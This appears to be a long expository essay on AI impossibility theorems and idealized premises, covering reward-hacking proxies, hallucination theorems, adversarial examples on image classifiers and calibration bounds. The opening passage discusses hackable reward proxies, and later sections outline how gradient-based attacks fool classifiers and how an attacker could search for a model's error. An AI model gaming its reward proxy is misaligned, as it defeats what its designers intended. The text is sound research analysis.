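Skalse and colleagues use their theorem to identify possible ways around its conclusion. They recommend limiting the possible policies, limiting how hard a system optimises, or looking for methods that don't optimise a reward at all. But any one of these changes may not be enough by itself. Allowing only finitely many policies usually guarantees that some interesting unhackable proxy exists, but the designers may have chosen a different one. For example, the proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even if the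 robot has just eight policies, one for each combination of rooms.

Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proposes reading AI impossibility results as design specifications. Each of its sixteen specifications has a computable boundary, a measured penalty for crossing it, and a design rule. One concerns systems that work in several stages, such as finding documents and then writing an answer from them. No single score can show which stage has failed, so engineers need at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

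Guo also claims that every fundamental limit of AI is a design rule. The halting problem shows that this is too strong if the boundary has to be exact. Engineers can still use a cautious boundary, such as allowing only loops that run a fixed number of times, if they accept excluding some programs that would have stopped.

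## Whether idealized premises weaken an explanation

A theorem's conclusion can depend on a premise that is false of every real system. Galileo's law of falling bodies leaves out air resistance, and Turing's proof about halting assumes that programs have unlimited memory. Such premises are called idealized when people know they are false but adopt them to make a proof possible or simple. Economists and philosophers of physics have argued for decades about whether idealized premises weaken an explanation.

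### Assumptions that have to be nearly true

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow accepted that all theory depends on assumptions that are "not quite true". But he held that an assumption needs to be reasonably realistic if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he called such assumptions "crucial".

He was criticizing a model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which a growing economy can keep all its workers and machines in use only if its labour force and capital grow at exactly the same rate. Suppose a country saves and invests 12% of its income, and a dollar of yearly output needs four dollars' worth of machines and buildings. Its capital can then grow by 12/4 = 3% a year. If the labour force grows by 4%, there are too few machines for the new workers and unemployment rises. If it grows by 2%, machines stand idle.

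Solow traced this result to the assumption that firms can never substitute labour for capital, and he dropped that assumption while keeping the others. With a standard formula for how labour and capital combine, the economy settles at 12/2 = 6 dollars of capital per dollar of output if the labour force grows by 2%, and at 12/4 = 3 dollars if it grows by 4%. Growth is steady in both cases, so the knife-edge result no longer holds.

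The same false assumption can be harmless in one theory and crucial in another. Solow gives the example of transport costs, which are a minor complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade but central to Johann von Thünen's theory of how farming is arranged around a town.

The philosopher John Earman proposed a similar rule for physics in 2004, that no effect counts as genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed" (quoted in *Not Quite Killing It*, 2025). The paper compares this with Pierre Duhem's principle of stability, which allows us to infer from a model only what remains approximately true when its assumptions are only approximately true.

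Nancy Cartwright accepts ignoring friction to find out what gravity does by itself. But many economic models also need assumptions that don't remove any disturbance, such as workers living for exactly two periods. She worries that if a result depends on these assumptions, the model doesn't show what its supposed mechanism would do anywhere else.

### Explanations that keep their idealizations

Other philosophers think that some explanations need falsehoods and are not weakened by them. In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discussed what they call a minimal model of a fluid, in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real fluid is like that, but the model reproduces the way water flows through a pipe. In their view, the explanation comes from showing that most of the details make no difference, including those in which the grid differs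 from water, and not from the model getting the important features of water right.

*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) describes two more positions of this kind. Alisa Bokulich argues that Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron orbits the nucleus much as a planet orbits the sun, explains the atom's behaviour even though electrons don't follow such orbits. Potochnik's more practical reason is that some idealizations are permanent because scientists have made little effort to remove them.

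Strevens takes a position between the two sides. Textbooks derive Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure doubles when its volume halves, by assuming that its molecules never collide with each other. They collide constantly, but in a thin gas the collisions make no difference to the law. Strevens thinks this makes the false assumption harmless, and even useful, because readers learn from it that collisions don't matter.

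The two sides often mean different things by removing an idealization. Quantum mechanics gives the same energy levels for hydrogen without Bohr's orbits, so removing the orbits takes away a helpful picture but leaves the effect. Water also still flows without the grid, by Batterman and Rice's own account. Neither example conflicts with Earman's rule, which is about effects that disappear when an idealization is removed. Cases are harder when the effect itself seems to need the idealization.

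### Relaxing the premise

These positions suggest a test. Relax the idealized premise towards the truth and see what happens to the conclusion. The premise is:

- irrelevant if the conclusion survives its removal;
- approximate if the conclusion weakens gradually as the premise is relaxed;
- essential if the conclusion vanishes.

The collisions in a gas are irrelevant to Boyle's law. An example from Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, shows an approximate premise. Without air, a falling body has speed gt after t seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second per second. With air resistance proportional to its speed, the speed is

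v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)),

where k measures the resistance. If k is 0.01 per second, the simple formula gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, and the true speed is 9.75. After 100 seconds it gives 980, and the true speed is about 619. The premise "there is no air" is equally false in both cases, but it does much more damage in the second.

The verdict can depend on how strictly someone states the conclusion. Solow considered economies in which firms can substitute labour for capital only within limits. If the capital needed for a dollar of output can vary between $3.90 and $4.10, the country above can sustain any growth rate from about 2.9% to 3.1%. Fixed proportions are therefore essential to the claim that only one exact rate is sustainable, since any flexibility makes it false. The weaker claim that only a narrow range is sustainable is nearly right for this economy, but becomes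 less so as the limits widen.

The test also requires measuring how far a premise is from the truth, which isn't always possible. Physicists sometimes treat an evaporating black hole as almost unchanging so that they can apply the conservation of energy. *Not Quite Killing It* argues that we can use the usual methods to find the description closest to an unchanging one, but not to determine whether it is close. Nobody can then show that the premise is approximately true, and the paper concludes that we aren't justified in using it to draw conclusions about real black holes.

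### What happens before infinity

Many idealized premises replace a large number with an infinite one. Norton distinguishes the value that a quantity approaches as a system grows from the value it has in an infinite system. He illustrates the difference with the ratio of surface area to volume:

| Shape | Ratio approached as it grows | Infinite shape |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule of radius 1, made ever longer | 2 | Cylinder, with a ratio of 2 |
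| Sphere, made ever larger | 0 | None, since no point is infinitely far from a centre |
| Sphere of radius 1, stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid | About 2.36 | Cylinder, with a ratio of 2 |

For a very long ellipsoid, 2.36 is an excellent approximation, but the infinite cylinder gives the wrong answer. Infinite models in physics can fail more dramatically. Norton shows that an infinite chain of weights and springs can start moving spontaneously, violating the conservation of energy, which no finite chain can do. When physicists find this behaviour, they add conditions to the infinite model until it matches the finite ones.

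Batterman's main example is a phase transition, such as water boiling. Thermodynamics describes it as a sudden jump, but the equations for any finite number of particles give only smooth curves, so the jump seems to require infinitely many particles. Norton replies that with enough particles the smooth curve is so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump. He adds that a real jump would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many atoms. Fletcher (2018), in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome*, argues that approximations can have the same advantages people claim for minimal models, even when no consistent infinite model exists.

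Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts that deducing the strict form of a behaviour can require an infinite limit. But he holds that only a weaker form, which already occurs in finite systems, is physically real. In one of his examples, a roulette wheel has N sectors that alternate between red and black. As N goes to infinity, the chance of red approaches exactly one half for any reasonably smooth pattern of spins. If the ball's chance of stopping at a point rises in proportion to the point's distance round the wheel, the favoured colour comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/(2N), which is 51.4% for 36 sectors and 50.1% for 360. Real wheels therefore give the two colours nearly equal chances, and we can explain this without an infinite wheel.

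Idealizations explain least when they are essential, meaning that the conclusion doesn't hold without them. For example, a conclusion that holds only in an infinite system describes something that no real system does. If real systems do something similar, that behavior follows from premises about large finite systems, and those premises can explain it.

### The diagonal argument about language models

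The hallucination theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs a "ground truth", a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, in such a way that every model on a list gets infinitely many answers wrong:

1. List every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. This is possible because each is a finite string of characters.
2. List the models, with a separate entry for every stage of each model's training. The list can include, for example, every model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input.
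3. Let the correct answer to s₀ be something other than what entry 0 gives. Let the correct answer to s₁ be something that neither entry 0 nor entry 1 gives, and continue in the same way.
4. Entry k is then wrong about sₖ and every later question.

Step 3 always has an answer left to choose, because it excludes only finitely many at a time. The models are trained on examples of the ground truth that the proof is still constructing, so Xu and colleagues order the list to make each entry come after all its training examples have been settled.

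Here is the start of such a table, with numbers as answers. The correct answer is always the smallest number that the entries so far don't give.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Entry 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Entry 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Entry 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Entry 2 is right about s₀ and entry 3 is right about s₁, because the proof hadn't reached those entries yet. Every entry is always wrong from its own place in the list onwards.

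The argument also works for any single computable model, because the stages of its training form a list. The truth that the model fails to match may differ from model to model. Suzuki and colleagues strengthened this result by constructing one truth that every computable model fails to match. No program can compute that truth, because such a program would itself be a language model that is always right.

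### Relaxing the theorem's premises

Some of the idealizations don't weaken the explanation because they favour the model. Xu and colleagues allow unlimited training examples and unlimited time, and still prove that the model fails. Taking these advantages away can't help the model. In the halting problem, by contrast, giving programs unlimited memory makes the checker's task harder.

The theorem also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) removes this premise by counting every answer as correct except the model's most likely one. With 1,000 possible answers, this guarantees only that the probability of error is at least 0.1%. Counting only the model's least likely answer as correct raises that minimum to 99.9%, so determinism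 is also irrelevant.

The conclusion changes if the model may decline to answer, because a model that always declines never hallucinates, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering many questions. Some programs print either "yes" or "no" and then stop. No model that always finishes can correctly say which word each of these programs prints, even if it may give any answer about programs that never stop. So a model that always finishes and never errs must decline some questions that have a definite answer.

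The premise that there are infinitely many questions is essential. Real models accept inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible questions is enormous but finite. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that infinitely many errors need infinitely many inputs. With finitely many questions, a program could in principle store all the correct answers in a table, whatever they are, so computability would no longer be an obstacle.

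Some error is still unavoidable in the finite case, but it comes from missing information rather than the limits of computation. Suppose each question has ten possible answers, the correct answers follow no pattern, and the model has seen the answers to half the questions. It can only guess the rest, so it gets at least 45% of all the questions wrong on average. With 90% of the answers seen, the figure falls to 9%, and with 99% it falls to 0.9%. Suzuki and colleagues use a general version of this calculation, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. This is the finite counterpart that Butterfield would tell us to look for.

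The theorem also depends on the freedom to choose any truth. Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list all the candidate truths, some model can learn any one of them perfectly from finitely many examples. The model goes down the list and uses the first candidate that fits every example so far. This works because each wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually fails to fit an example. Suzuki and colleagues reasonably object that nobody knows whether the truth about the real world belongs to such a list, but the theorem's supporters also don't know whether that truth is one that defeats our models.

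Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments include a failure that their theorem can't explain. They asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, to return the fifth character of a string. The theorem about lists implies that some models can learn this task perfectly, yet none of the five could do it reliably for strings of 256 characters. In another test, the models had to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model with polynomial running time must eventually fail. But all five had already failed at length seven, where the full answer is 128 strings, or 896 characters. The limit on how fast a model's output can grow doesn't explain failure on such a short answer.

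Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that consults a database, because the database supplies information beyond the training examples. Shi and colleagues go further and prove that a model with access to an "oracle" never hallucinates, but their proof lets the model copy each answer from a source that is right by definition. If the source is wrong about 3% of the questions people ask, a model that copies it will be wrong about them too, and a real database has no entry for most possible questions.

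### How much an infinite set of errors can weigh

Some writers treat the theorem as an explanation of practical failures. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says it has "profound practical implications" for how people develop and use LLMs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* infers from infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

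A worked example shows how rare infinitely many errors can be, which was the point of the reply by Suzuki and colleagues. Suppose questions are strings of zeros and ones. A question has length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and all 2ⁿ strings of that length are equally likely. A model makes exactly one error at each length from 20 upwards. The probability of hitting the error at length n is 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 4⁻ⁿ, so the total is

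4⁻²⁰ + 4⁻²¹ + 4⁻²² + … = (4/3) × 4⁻²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹².

A service that answered a billion such questions a day would expect one error in a little over two years.

The diagonal proof produces many more errors than this, since each model is wrong about every question from some point on. But even that can be rare:

| Errors | Questions people ask | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| One at each length from 20 | Length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
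| All questions of length 20 or more | Length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All questions of length 20 or more | Only those of length 20 or more | 1 |

All three rows have infinitely many errors, so "pervasive" doesn't follow.

The memorising learner of Suzuki and colleagues can do well against a truth designed to defeat every model because the programs it produces come late in the list of models. The nth program in the list is wrong from the nth question onwards, so a program that answers the first million questions correctly can't be among the first million entries. More training data produces a program further down the list, whose guaranteed errors begin later.

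Suzuki and colleagues admit that whether tiny probabilities of error are acceptable depends on the use. They appeal to engineering practice in data compression. Claude Shannon proved that a long message can be shortened almost to the limit set by its information content if one accepts a tiny risk of losing it. The sequences that such a code can't handle may vastly outnumber those it can, but they hardly ever occur.

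### The reply's own idealizations

The positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues also rests on idealized premises, and the same test applies to them. The most obvious premise is that there is enough data. Suppose an alphabet has 27 characters, and 99% of questions are at most ten characters long (about the length of "who was he"). To guarantee an error rate just above 2%, with 98% confidence, their formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ training examples. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the truth, no better method avoids exponential growth in the amount of data needed.

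So if the premise fails by a realistic margin, the guarantee is useless. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any useful guarantee has to exploit the patterns in real language, not that chatbots need this much data. That seems right, but then their theorem can't explain why real models succeed, just as the diagonal theorem can't explain why they fail. Their theorem does show that infinitely many errors don't imply a high error rate, since a single possible counterexample is enough to show this.

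Saying in advance how much data will be enough also requires knowing something about how long questions tend to be. Without that, for any fixed amount of data there is some truth and some distribution of questions that gives an average error rate of at least a half. This premise is much easier to satisfy, because a company can record the lengths of the questions it receives. Even if nobody knows the lengths, the error rate falls towards zero as the data grows, but nobody can say beforehand how quickly.

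A more troublesome premise is that training questions come from the same source as the questions people ask later. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* points out that this premise describes a closed environment. If 2% of next month's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, no amount of old data will teach a memorising learner the answers. The premise is approximate, since the guarantee still covers the other 98% of questions.

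When somebody chooses the questions in order to cause errors, the total probability of error is irrelevant, and the risk depends on how hard the easiest error is to find. In the worked example, the total probability is 1.2 × 10⁻¹², and one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 is bad. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer and try 1,000 strings a second will find that string within 18 minutes, and can then use it every time. If the shortest bad string had 40 digits, the same search could take 35 years.

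However, the diagonal theorem doesn't help the attacker much. Its proof makes a model fail by defining the correct answers to differ from the model's, whereas an attacker can choose only the questions.

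## Adversarial examples, and whether real images meet the premise

Attackers who can choose only the inputs still do very well against image classifiers. They take a picture that the classifier labels correctly and change its colours slightly, so that a person sees the same thing but the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. CIFAR-10, a standard test, consists of small photographs that each show one of ten things, such as a horse or a ship. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. If an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy falls to zero.

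A typical attack calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the network's error, nudges every value in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the training pictures this way and teach the network to label the altered pictures correctly. This helps but doesn't solve the problem, and since 2018 several groups have offered impossibility theorems to explain why.

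### Why concentrated data rule out robust classifiers

The theorems assume that the data are concentrated, meaning that every set with a noticeable probability, say 1%, lies close to almost all the data. If that holds and a classifier gets 1% of pictures wrong, nearly every other picture is close to one it gets wrong, so an attacker can cause an error by changing the picture slightly.

On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small region can be close to nearly all of the surface. On a globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches 11.5 degrees from the pole, and its edge has to move another 157 degrees before the cap covers 99%. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. On a sphere in that many dimensions, the edge has to move only about 4.8 degrees. Nearly all the surface lies close to the equator,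 so a cap covers 1% when its edge is just short of the equator and 99% when its edge is just past it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that caps expand more slowly than any other shape, so an error region of the same size but a different shape would be close to at least as much of the sphere.

The general result takes little more than definitions. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let E(ε) be everything within a distance ε of E. The classifier's error rate is the probability of E, and its adversarial risk is the probability of E(ε). The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that E(ε) can have when E has a probability of at least α. It follows that

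adversarial risk ≥ h(error rate, ε).

This is a claim about a rate, unlike the diagonal argument about hallucination, and it does not refer to neural networks. Its strength depends entirely on the size of h, which varies with the data and the distance measure.

Several theorems each show that h is large for a particular kind of data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces them back to Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who proved one in 2018 for data spread evenly over spheres. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues proved one for images that a smooth generator makes from random noise.

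Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem that applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any small change that alters the classifier's answer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state it for pictures whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns less than half of all possible pictures to a class, a picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a distance ε, with a probability of at least

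1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If the class were spread evenly over all possible pictures, U would be 1, and a distance of 1 would be enough for 99.3% of them, however many colour values they had. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, that distance amounts to a typical change of 1.8% of the full range in each value. In a picture of 400 by 400 pixels, it is 0.14%.

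Real photographs are not an even sample of all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. But the premise can be partly met, so researchers can try to measure how closely photographs meet it.

### The first measurements

Nobody can calculate h for images, because nobody knows their distribution and there are far too many possible error regions to check. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for an error region that covers the required share of images but has as few other images nearby as possible. They grouped the images in the most crowded parts of the space into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They reasoned that a mistake inside a crowded cluster would put the whole cluster within an attacker's reach. They then counted how many images in a separate test set lay within ε of the region.

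They compared the results with classifiers that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white.

| | MNIST, change of 0.3 | CIFAR-10, change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the region found | 1.35% | 14.22% |
| Adversarial risk of the region found | 8.28% | 29.21% |
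| Error rate of the trained classifier | 1.20% | 12.70% |
| Adversarial risk of the trained classifier | 10.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for a risk of at most 29.21% at this error rate. That is about half of the trained classifier's risk, and the remaining nearly 24 points need another explanation. On MNIST the two risks are close, which Mahloujifar and colleagues took to suggest that the trained classifier was near the limit. If so, concentration accounts for most of the failure there.

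The conclusion about CIFAR-10 is sound, but the one about MNIST isn't. A search for error regions can only give an upper bound on h, and the true value may be much lower. The same paper contained a warning sign. When the attack was limited by the total distance between two pictures instead of the change to each pixel, the search on MNIST found a region with a risk of 2.12%, whereas the best trained classifier had a risk of 20%.

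An error region isn't a usable classifier either. We can define a classifier that is wrong inside the region and right everywhere else, but building it from that definition would require already knowing all the right answers. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a classifier might be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible. Their measurements limit how much concentration can explain, but they don't show that anyone can build a more robust classifier.

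### A better search

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tried a simpler shape, which consists of everything on one side of a flat boundary. If data follow the same bell curve in every direction, this is the shape that expands most slowly, and

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This let them test both searches on artificial data for which they knew the answer. For an error region covering 5% of the data, with an attacker who could change each value by one standard deviation, the true figure was 25.95%. The new search found a region with a risk of 26.37%, and the best that the old one found was 89.75%.

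The new search also did much better on real images. On MNIST, it found a region with an error rate of 1.25% and a risk of 1.75%. On CIFAR-10, it found one with an error rate of 5.22% and a risk of 6.28%, while the old search had found a risk of 18.13% at a similar error rate.

So the close match on MNIST in 2019 came from a poor search. Attacks had raised the trained classifier's failure rate from 1.20% to 10.70%, and concentration can account for only about half a percentage point of that rise. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these tests. The theorem is still valid, but its lower bound for these images is barely above the ordinary error rate.

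### Where classifiers make their mistakes

The region that expands most slowly may be a strange place for a classifier to go wrong. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two bell-shaped clusters of data, one for each label. Suppose the clusters are equally large and centred at −2 and 2 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, and the right label depends on which side of zero a point lies. A classifier may make errors on 1% of the data:

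- If all the errors lie at the far left, below about −4.05, an attacker who can move points by 0.5 raises the failures to 3.0%.
- If the classifier draws its boundary slightly too far to the right, the errors lie between 0 and about 0.18, and the same attacker raises the failures to 7.5%.

The first classifier is more robust, but it mislabels points that any sensible method would label correctly. Learned classifiers tend to make mistakes like those of the second. The concentration function doesn't depend on labels, so it allows both kinds of error equally.

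Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to pictures that people find hard to label. For each CIFAR-10 test photograph, they had the answers of many people. They scored its label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. It averages below 0.1 over all the test photographs, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust classifiers get wrong. For a classifier with 8% ordinary errors, the estimated limit on accuracy under attack was 90% when the search covered all error regions, and about 82% when it covered only those with an average score of at least 0.17. The best classifier at the time reached 66%. Attacks therefore lowered that classifier's accuracy by 26 points. Concentration could account for about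 2 of those points, and uncertain labels for another 8.

The limit of 82% also comes from a search, so a better search might raise it. The threshold of 0.17 comes from the errors of existing classifiers, so the limit may not hold for a future classifier that makes different mistakes. Letting a classifier decline photographs with uncertain labels may be a practical remedy. When Zhang and Evans let one classifier decline the 2% with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every photograph it declined.

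### A different sense of concentration

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that nearly all the pictures in a class lie within a tiny fraction of the space of possible pictures. The earlier theorems use the word differently, which is why this result sounds like their opposite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling such data "localized".

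Data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are concentrated but not localized. Two tight clusters far apart are localized, but because a set of mistakes inside one cluster is far from every point in the other, the data aren't concentrated.

The proof also depends on how volume is distributed in high dimensions. If a classifier is robust to changes of size ε, most pictures of some class must lie at least ε inside the region that gets that class's label. Cutting 1% off the radius of a ball leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions. So the pictures safe from attack must fit into an extremely small volume.

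Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localized in regions that are far enough apart. Localization alone isn't enough, since two classes might occupy the same small region. As a counterexample to the claim that every classifier on a sphere is vulnerable, they put one class within 0.1 of a point P, packed ever more densely towards P, and spread the other evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density U has no upper limit here, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. If a classifier draws its boundary 0.2 from P, an attacker who can move points by less than 0.1 can't push any member of the first class across it. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, far from the boundary, so those points are safe too.

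This result, like the 2019 measurements, establishes only that a robust classifier exists. It gives no general method for finding one.

### Attacks on sharper pictures

Most of these measurements used very small pictures, whereas the theorems are about high dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images to several sizes. They then estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held each class. The boxes for the seeds had an average volume of about e^(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96, where n is the number of colour values in a picture. So the classes are strongly localized, and become more so as resolution increases.

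This makes U enormous. With the figure for the smallest pictures, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if the attacker can typically change each colour value by more than half its full range, which is more than enough to turn any picture plain grey. The estimate is rough, because each class had only a few hundred original pictures and the researchers had to add many flipped, cropped and filtered copies. But for the bound to apply to a typical change of 1%, the estimated exponent of 0.80 would have to be more than 2,000 times too large.

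Even so, attacks became easier as the pictures' resolution rose. The researchers trained 192 networks, with several designs and defences. As the width of the seed pictures rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the typical change to each value needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly fell from about 6.6 to 1.7 on the scale of 255. The other two sets showed the same trend. The total distance between the original and the altered picture grew, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, because there were 39 times as many values to change. For evenly spread data, the distance that guarantees a successful attack wouldn't grow at all.

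Based on the theorems, one would expect attacks to get easier in higher dimensions, but the theorems' premise fails for these images, so they don't explain why this happened. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in how geometry interacts with real data or in the design of neural networks.

### What is left to explain

The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench labels 93.68% of ordinary photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Another classifier initially scored 75.28% under attack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. Attacks are searches too, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe.

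The leader's adversarial risk is therefore 26.29%, lower than the 29.21% that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated in 2019. This doesn't refute the theorem, because their figure was for an error region covering 14% of pictures, and the leader's ordinary error rate is only 6.32%. The estimate by Prescott and colleagues, a risk of 6.28% at an error rate of 5.22%, is a better comparison. Attacks raise the leader's error rate by about 20 percentage points, and concentration can explain roughly one of those points.

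Madry and colleagues' classifier, by comparison, scores 87.14% on ordinary photographs and 44.04% under attack on the same leaderboard, so attacks lower its accuracy by 43 points. Bartoldson and colleagues later used a larger network and 300 million artificial training pictures, with the same test photographs. Much of the failure therefore seems to depend on training methods, data and computing power.

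Bartoldson and colleagues predict that this kind of progress will level off at about 90% accuracy. Even approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. To find out why accuracy levels off there, they showed the 2,629 attacked photographs that their classifier got wrong to three team members and GPT-4. They judged that 727 no longer clearly matched their official labels. In 39% of those 727, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same answer as the classifier.

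The benchmark marks these answers wrong because it keeps the original label. They may not be errors under the concentration theorem's definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the truth about the altered picture. The classifier's score rises to 79.49% without the 727 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set and 96% without the invalid photographs, assuming that people would recognise every photograph the network got right. Three people are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

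That leaves 1,902 failures, about 19% of the test set, on photographs that people could still recognise. The network may have got up to 632 of these wrong even without an attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that concentration alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

Other theorems concern the learner instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes earlier results showing that robust learning can require much more data or computation than ordinary learning. This might be why nobody has found the robust classifiers that the measurements don't rule out. The paper itself proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network with random weights. But training changes the weights, so applying this theorem to a trained classifier requires a further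 argument that the learned weights are vulnerable for the same reason.

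## Hallucination, and what happens when the premises are changed

Researchers studying adversarial examples mostly measured whether a theorem's premise holds for real images, but in work on hallucination they have also changed the premises, both in experiments on models and in new proofs. They started from a statistical theorem that, unlike the diagonal arguments, gives a minimum rate of hallucination and ties that rate to something people can count in the training data.

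### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so a model that hasn't seen it can only guess. The model in the theorem answers no questions. It just produces statements, and its hallucination rate is the probability that a statement it produces is false. The theorem is

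hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − small terms.

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. It estimates how much the training data has missed, a method that goes back to Turing. Suppose the training data has n documents with one fact each, and we draw one more document from the same source. Its fact is new exactly when it is unique among all n + 1 documents. Since the documents come in random order, the last is as likely as any other to contain a unique fact, so the chance of a new fact is close to the once-seen share.

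A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A language model's statements can be grouped by the probability with which the model produces them. The model is calibrated if it produces statements from each group as often as they occur in the source of its training data. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated.

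The proof relies on these premises:

- Each document contains at most one such fact.
- The training documents contain no errors, and they are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.
- All unseen statements would, on average, turn up equally often in future documents.

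Take a million documents about people's lunches, 400,000 of which state a fact that appears nowhere else. The once-seen share is 40%. Suppose there are a million false statements for every true one, and the model's miscalibration is 5%. If r is the ratio of true to false statements and δ is the chance of error we accept, the small terms are

3r/δ + √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

With δ at 1%, they come to 0.03% and 0.62%. The model therefore hallucinates at least 34% of the time.

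A calibrated model has to assign unseen statements about as much probability as they will have in future documents, which is 40% here. Nearly all unseen statements are false and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 40% falls on falsehoods.

A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. One that only repeats its training documents never hallucinates, but by the theorem its miscalibration must be at least 39%. The theorem's minimum hallucination rate could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a model that comes very close to it. In this example, that model would pick an unseen statement at random 40% of the time and a training fact at random otherwise. It would be useless, but almost perfectly calibrated, and would hallucinate at most 40% of the time.

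Kalai and Vempala don't claim that their theorem explains every hallucination. Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but most real references appear in several places, so the theorem gives little reason to expect invented ones. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic errors either, since a model can learn the rules.

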